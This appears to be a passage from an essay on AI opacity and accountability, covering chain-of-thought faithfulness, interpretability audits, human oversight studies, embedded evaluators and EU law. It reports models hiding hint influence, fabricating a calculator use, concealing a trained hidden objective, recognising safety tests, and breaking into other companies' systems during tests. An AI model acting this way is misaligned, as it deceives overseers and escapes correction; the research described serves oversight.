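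The model produced its explanation of 36 + 59 by a different process from its answer, so the explanation is a poor guide even to how the same model would add 37 and 58. This hardly matters for a sum that anyone can check, but it would matter if a bank asked its model why it had refused a loan and sent the explanation to the applicant.

### Reasoning that a model writes down first

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems more promising as evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model produces the answer partly from what it has just written. But the chain of thought may still omit factors that determined the answer.

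In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A, followed by a new question. The models often chose A again, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons for it. This and a similar trick reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

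Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question twice, once with a hint at the answer and once without. If the model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably influenced it, and they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. These results show that a chain of thought can't be treated as a complete record. They don't measure how often an ordinary chain of thought is wrong, because they cover only older models and one kind of omission, which the researchers set up themselves.

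Researchers can sometimes distinguish a faithful chain of thought from an invented one by tracing the model's computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues saw it compute the square root of 64, as its text implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers then added to the prompt that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, and the trace showed that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Whenever the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's reasoning ended at that answer. However, they had guessed beforehand what they would find, and an auditor with no such suspicion would have a harder job.

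Chains of thought can be useful for monitoring even if they are incomplete. If an agent writes that it will skip a safety check and then skips it, a monitor can stop it without knowing anything about its weights. Gizmodo reported that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) then stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

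Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that Astra's design would set a precedent and that other companies would go further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI. He urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. His request shows how much this kind of opacity depends on what companies choose to build. Although Matthias treated the loss of insight as something that comes with learning machines, a developer can decide to keep a model's reasoning readable, despite some drawbacks, and others can ask why if it doesn't.

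### Concepts the model has not written down

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a way to look for reasoning that a model does not write out. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the model's current internal state would make it more likely to write, now or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

They make a small change to the activations h at one layer and measure how it alters the activations at the final layer, for the current word and the ones after it. Averaging this effect over a thousand texts gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. A further table W, which the model already has, turns final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Leaving aside some rescaling, the lens is

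word scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to use if the occasion arises. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words in many situations, rather than the word it is about to write.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. They used a lens that shows a model's internal activity as words. The model copied the sentence, and halfway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before the model answered. When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

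This is further evidence against Matthias's first claim, because here researchers read a calculation that appeared nowhere in the output. The lens is also relevant to models that recognise tests. During some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the internal patterns behind those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the test had not otherwise revealed. An auditor with this tool can look for signs that the model has detected a test, and try to switch the detection off. She would still have to ask whether a model with part of its internal state removed behaves as the intact model would in ordinary use.

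The patterns the lens can read never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 93 per cent of the model's representation of a concept lay outside those patterns. These percentages measure the size of the numbers inside the model, and a small part may still have a large effect on its answers. Swapping the readable part of a concept put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5 per cent.

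The lens seems to find much of what the model can report. But with these patterns suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of what it does therefore happens outside these patterns. If a triage program's bias against older patients came from that automatic processing, the lens might never show the word "old". Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect, and it can read only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article responding to the announcement, remarked that people had already heard several claims of reading a model's mind.

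### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can often find something they planted in a model, but this is harder for people who don't know what was planted. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether such people could find a hidden objective that it had trained a version of Claude to pursue.

The company first taught the model a list of 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was to give recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The company then trained the model to exploit these biases and to conceal this when anyone asked. Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat, the three teams that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model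 messages and read its answers, did not find it.

The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so access to the weights may not fully explain why they did better. VentureBeat describes two techniques that helped. One was the sparse autoencoder, which revealed features connected with the hidden objective even when the conversation was about something else. The other was to make the model write the user's next message. The model had learned to hide the objective only in its own replies, and when writing as the user it sometimes revealed it in full. This second technique requires special access to the model, but no understanding of the network's internals.

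Lindsey and colleagues later examined a model trained in this way, knowing what its objective was. One feature, which represented the invented biases, was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 questions when they removed the conversational format. One of these biases was a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model wrote such verses about 85 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it to. In the case they studied, suppressing the features for the biases cut the chance of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The company could have learned much less by asking the model, since it denied having the objective.

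In a larger comparison, however, testing from the outside worked better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of a model made by Meta. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess it in two ways, with a separate model for each combination, making 56 in all. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

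With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tools, which used a second model to write many varied prompts and passed the audited model's responses to the agent, raised the rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. The tools that read or altered the model's internals all did worse. On one of the easier groups of models, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but they made little difference on harder ones. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped in the 2025 exercise, gave little benefit on any group.

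The contrast may arise because the investigator in *AuditBench* was a small language model rather than a team of specialists. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool turned up the right evidence, the model sometimes ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results, or failed to draw the conclusion. Skilled people might do better with the same tools. But an inspection method that works only for a few specialists, most of whom work for the developers, would not be much use to a court or a hospital. For now, these results support Kroll's view that outsiders can learn a lot by testing a system without reading its weights, provided they test it in enough different ways.

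### Looking for what is missing

Matthias's second claim, that we can't see what a network lacks, has held up much better, although research on language models has produced a relevant finding. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responded that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this response to features that mean roughly "can't answer" and are active by default. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name suppress them and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model invented a sport for Batkin.

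An auditor might therefore check, for a given question, whether the model's internal state indicates that it lacks the answer. This is more than Matthias thought possible. But the signal seems to reflect whether the model recognises the name, not whether it knows the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Its features for a familiar name had partly suppressed the ones that would have made it decline. The signal failed in the kind of case where users would most need it, since a confident answer about a well-known person is easy to believe. It also works one question at a time, so an auditor can't use it to list what the model doesn't know.

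When researchers find no trace of a process inside a model, the process may be absent or their method may have missed it. They found no trace of a real calculation behind a model's answer for the cosine of 23,423, but could not rule one out. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their dictionary of features may have lacked one for the planned word, and they could not tell which. The same difficulty arises when researchers want to show that a model has no dangerous goal.

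Samuel Marks, a lead author of the 2025 audit, told VentureBeat that if the people who are best at finding hidden goals examine a model and find none, this "will provide some assurance". How much it provides depends on how often they find a goal that is there. Let p be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit and d the probability that the auditors would detect it. If they never report a goal that doesn't exist, the probability that remains after they find nothing is

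p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability that a model has a hidden goal, p, is 10 per cent before an audit. If the audit's detection rate, d, is 58 per cent, the best rate in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers that probability to about 4.5 per cent. If d is 95 per cent, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6 per cent. Both results are useful, but neither shows that the goal is absent. The calculation is also generous because it leaves out false alarms. The agent in *AuditBench* had to make ten guesses about a model with one planted behaviour, so most of its guesses were wrong, and people would soon ignore a real auditor who raised that many false alarms. We also know d only for goals that researchers planted. A goal that arose by accident in training might be much harder or much easier to find.

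Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this should raise our confidence in its safety only very modestly, because there is a significant chance that the methods would miss a problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that such research will not reliably detect a deceptive model by itself and should be one safeguard among several. Earlier that year, his team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at recognising harmful requests.

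Optimists expect the tools to improve quickly enough to matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The tools have improved since March 2025, when it took hours to trace how a model processed a short prompt. By July 2026 the Jacobian lens could display the concepts at every layer as a model read a text. But a tool can display more concepts without finding most problems, and *AuditBench* came closer to measuring how well tools find problems. Even a method that met Amodei's target would miss some problems, and nobody would know which models had them.

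Narrower claims of absence are easier to support. The hospital can rerun its program, changing only the patient's age. If she still loses the appointment at every age it tries, the entry for her age did not decide her case. The program might still have disadvantaged her for being old through something correlated with age, such as the number of medicines she takes. To test for this, the hospital would need to compare many older and younger patients with equal need for the scan, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared black and white patients. It would also have to think of the question first. For a small network, the list of training examples is still a better guide to what is missing than anything researchers can read in the weights.

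## Whether human reviewers and auditors can provide accountability

A hospital can rerun its triage program with only the patient's age changed, but someone must have the time to do this and be able to act on the result. Most frameworks for governing AI rely on such people. They call for human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can correct or overrule it, and often for outside auditors to examine the system. Meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it, also depends on people who can do what a procedure requires, and experiments now give some idea of when they can.

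### What a reviewer needs

The radiologist who checks the lung network's results needs five things to correct its mistakes:

- relevant information, such as the scan, the patient's history and the kinds of tumour the network tends to miss;
- the competence to read the scan without help;
- enough time to read it;
- the authority to overrule the network without risking her job;
- an independent basis for disagreeing, such as a reading she wrote down before she saw the network's.

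Organisations easily forget that human reviewers need an independent basis for judging a system's output. An official who sees only a risk score of 87 has no grounds for thinking it should be 40, however experienced he is.

Even a well-placed reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers. After her review, the share of wrong answers is

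e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

A human reviewer lowers a system's error rate only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces by overruling correct answers. Suppose a system that reads scans for tumours is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the reviewer catches half its mistakes. To lower the error rate, she must wrongly overrule fewer than 2.6 per cent of its correct answers. If she overrules 5 per cent of them, the error rate rises from 5 to 7.25 per cent. A hospital might still accept that if the tumours she catches matter more than the needless follow-up scans she orders.

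Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight, since organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff.

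### Clear models and unusual apartments

A readable model should help reviewers, because they can see how it reached its answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment and added $350,000 for every bathroom. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the formula itself.

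People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict. However, they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though they would have done better if they had accepted its prices.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole country, and in the fourth. The test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures the usual spread between people's answers). Transparency made people modestly worse at correcting the formula's mistake, which it was meant to help them do.

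The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they learned about the model. It also practically disappeared in the fourth when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the figures in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. The effect of the warning is better evidence for this, because the researchers assigned the warning at random, whereas the third experiment differed from the earlier ones in several ways.

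People earning $2.50 or less to guess apartment prices have much less at stake than a judge. The result also weakens Rudin's case for readable models less than it appears to. The researchers could invent an apartment that would expose the formula's fault because they could read the formula and see what it would do with extra bathrooms. Seeing the formula hindered only the people who had to judge one case after another. A hospital might therefore give the formula to whoever approves the system, and warn its doctors when a patient is unusual.

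### Professionals who get wrong advice

Doctors also follow bad advice from AI. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw advice from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians were also shown the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model, which were plainly irrelevant to the disease. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily have been due to chance.

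Training reviewers to use AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with 20 hours of such training each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent and the others scored 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

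To isolate the harm from wrong AI advice, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with AI advice. They found that wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't seem to make these reversals more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors larger.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. When Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested classification, the least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time if the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent if it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. But using AI may erode the skills reviewers need. A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy centres found that doctors detected precancerous growths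 in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so some other change at those centres may explain the decline.

### When reviewers catch mistakes

The best evidence that human reviewers can catch a tool's errors comes from Allegheny County. A technical fault caused the county's child-welfare screening tool to display some wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared these with the scores staff should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could assess the family without the score. Because experienced staff were making real decisions, the finding is more relevant to public agencies than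 experiments in which people guess apartment prices.

A hospital can also test the people and the software together. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, while in the comparison group two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in the software group, with 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the software, but a hospital that copied this arrangement would have solid evidence to give a regulator.

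### Oversight as a justification for bad systems

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks most agencies have no evidence that human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on people for oversight that research suggests people usually can't provide. He also argued that these policies make matters worse, because an agency that would struggle to defend a flawed algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice.

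Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Like Kroll, Green puts the burden on the people who choose the system. Green's claim that oversight makes bad systems acceptable is harder to test than his claim about reviewers, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would otherwise have abandoned. But the experience of Dutch parents shows that a reviewer can be present and contribute very little.

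From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why an application had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score, and the officials couldn't see when it had.

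An official in that position can look through the file for something wrong, and a high score leads him to expect it. Many parents had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature or a minor payment, and the authority demanded that they repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

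Explaining the scores would have helped an official notice that nationality was among the reasons for them, but it would not have been enough to protect the families. The authority read the law as requiring full repayment even for small errors, and for years the courts agreed, so better-informed reviewers would still have lacked the power to be lenient. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies rather than through the model.

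### The person nearest the machine

A reviewer who can't prevent a mistake may still be blamed for it. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator of an automated system can protect the company behind it. The best-known example is the operator of an Uber test car.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would enter the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to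 account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking.

Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was supposed to take over if something went wrong. She was looking down, and a television programme was streaming on her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, and in 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

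Elish's metaphor only partly fits. Vasquez neglected her one task, and the investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. But they also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly and having no adequate way to deal with complacency. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had shown in the 1940s that people watching a dial for rare signals start to miss more of them within half an hour, yet Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its managers could foresee that an operator's attention would lapse as well as Vasquez could foresee the danger of looking at her phone. Uber paid compensation, but Vasquez was the only one to get a criminal record.

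### What an auditor can find out

Auditors can spend weeks on one system instead of having to react within seconds. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that how much auditors learn depends on their access. Suppose the lung network an auditor is examining has learned to recognise the scanner that a hospital keeps for its sickest patients.

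An auditor with black-box access can submit scans and read the results. She could discover a scanner-related fault by comparing results for similar patients scanned on different scanners, but only if she thinks to check whether the scanner matters.

White-box access lets the auditor examine and alter the network's weights and activations. She can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, and use this to search efficiently for scans that make the network fail. She can also test whether the activations differ between scanners. If nobody can tell from the activations which scanner took a picture, that is better evidence that the network doesn't rely on the scanner than a long series of passed tests. She can train a language model a little further to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

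Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. With this access, the auditor might find that most of the cancers in the training data came from one scanner, and that an engineer reported this before the product's release. Interviews with staff can reveal similar facts. The engineer's report would matter most to a forum in Bovens's sense, because it concerns the developer's conduct and would show, as testing could not, that the developer knew about the problem.

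In *AuditBench*, questioning from the outside worked better than white-box access, so white-box access looks less valuable than Casper and colleagues argued, at least for auditors who aren't specialists. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, since it yields evidence about the actual system, works for every type of model and carries less risk of leaks. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong a claim for a model that can recognise a test.

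Developers object that giving auditors access to a model could expose trade secrets, or let a dangerous model leak to people who would misuse it. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the model's weights, or work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on similar terms, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts. Casper and colleagues also expected developers to limit auditors' access unless the law prevented it.

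### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, going much further than they had before. The pledges followed incidents in which both companies' models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

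Anthropic began to keep its pledge within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started receiving such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly.

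These terms are an improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that a METR review published five days later, under an older agreement, relied entirely on Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, though it made no redactions. Other evaluators still have less freedom than METR. Reuters reported that those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

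OpenAI has delivered less. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Depending on the task, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

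This is far more than black-box access, but less than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. One critic told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

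The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but complains that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This right is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing, but an engineer's warning that nobody wrote down could still stay secret.

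Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, their former colleagues now have a reason to be cautious. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal had proposed protecting whistleblowers as a way around corporate secrecy about algorithms. This would also help auditors, since employees can tell them which documents to ask for.

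The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company they examine. But the first evaluator it named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture is too large to depend on the fee, but it has a partnership to protect. METR has no such partnership, but it can't compel a company to answer questions or punish it for a bad answer. Under Bovens's definition, the evaluators supply information, and another body would have to impose consequences.

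Access is also of limited use without enough people to examine the material. The three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An auditor who relies on such agents is in much the same position as the radiologist with her network. She needs to read a random sample of the records herself before she sees the agents' summaries, or she will have no independent basis for rejecting them.

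## How law and public inquiries assign responsibility without full explanation

Outside evaluators can publish what they find at an AI company, but they can't make it answer questions or pay victims. Courts can do both, and they have long done so without knowing exactly what went wrong. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California upheld an award to Gladys Escola, a waitress, after a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in her hand and cut it badly. She couldn't show what was wrong with the bottle, but the court held that the jury could infer from the explosion that the bottling company had been careless.

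Opacity matters most in law when the result depends on why somebody did something, and least when it depends on what a product did or what records a company kept.

### Intent, foreseeability and causation

Bathaee (2018) argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that opaque systems undermine two kinds of test used throughout American law. Intent tests concern what a person was trying to do, and causation tests concern, among other things, whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

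Laws that depend on intent are hard to apply to opaque systems. For example, American law prohibits spoofing, which is placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone fills them, because such orders give other traders a false idea of demand. Cancelling an order is usually legal, so a prosecutor has to prove what the trader intended, often from messages to colleagues. Suppose a firm trains a neural network only to make money, and the network starts placing and cancelling orders in the same pattern. The network sent no messages, and a prosecutor may be unable to tell from its weights whether it was following a plan or reacting to changing prices.

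Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds either. They usually do this by treating the intention of a senior officer, or of an employee acting in the course of his job, as the company's own. But this requires a human who had the intention, and in the trading example no one did.

Negligence law usually limits liability to harms of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, which raises the problem that Matthias described. The legal scholar Pinchas Huberman warns that it may be impossible to trace a learning machine's harmful effects to wrongdoing by its designer, manufacturer or user.

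Bathaee proposed a sliding scale, rejecting both strict liability for all opaque systems and a general requirement of transparency. Courts could largely keep their usual tests when a model only helps a person decide. If the model acts by itself, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers and users set, and how carefully they monitored it. The trading firm would have to explain whether it had limited cancellations and whether anyone had checked the order records.

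Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that lawyers mislead themselves when they call AI "unexplainable". She says AI harms people only through particular applications, and the main difficulty is that so many people's conduct contributes to the harm. She is right about most negligence claims, since a court can compare a firm's precautions with those of a careful firm without examining how the network works. Her argument is weaker for spoofing, because carelessness alone does not amount to the offence.

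Courts have also tolerated opacity that they could have removed. Eric Loomis's judge considered his COMPAS score at sentencing, although the program's maker kept its method secret. Ruling on his case in 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided that the score does not determine the sentence and that a written warning describes the secrecy and the program's limits. Chesterman points out in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that a court order can deal with this kind of secrecy. With the warning, judges know to be careful with the score, but they still can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

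### A refusal over ten euros a month

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but it did not tell her enough to understand her score.

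An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, thought the agency had already told CK enough, so she went to court again. An expert concluded that she needed the personal data behind her score, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Viennese court thought a check was necessary because the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good.

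The Court of Justice ruled that an explanation must describe the procedure and principles the agency actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient, because most people could not follow either. It may be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

This resembles the counterfactual explanation the bank gave its loan applicant, and an agency can produce one even for a neural network. The requirement to describe what the agency *actually* applied is more demanding, because a plausible but unfaithful list of factors from a method such as SHAP would not meet it. If CK suspects the explanation is false, she also needs somebody to check it against the model.

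Under the ruling, an agency that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much CK may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as in camera review, in which a judge examines the material in private. Austrian law had generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake, but the Court held that a country can't decide such cases in advance. Claiming a trade secret is therefore no longer enough to deny access, although CK had to wait more than five years after her first victory for this ruling.

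The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A lender could still argue that one of its employees made the decision. Token approval by an employee is not supposed to count, but an applicant would find it hard to prove that the approval was token.

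### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly closes this gap. A person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output even if an employee took the final step. The right covers significant decisions in listed areas, such as credit, recruitment and public benefits, when the person believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might have to say that the score was decisive and that its staff reject everyone who scores below 30, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to explain how the network produced a score of 20.

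The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use the outputs properly. Developers must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and foreseeable risks, and must design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule or stop it. These tasks don't require her to follow the network's computation, but the experiments with doctors suggest that she may struggle with them in practice.

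Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in 2026, deferred the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the legislators' reasons. The right to an explanation is in a separate part of the Act but covers only high-risk systems, so anyone who relied on it before December 2027 could expect a dispute over whether it had taken effect. The delay does not affect CK's right under data-protection law, because the AI Act leaves that law almost unchanged, as the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms.

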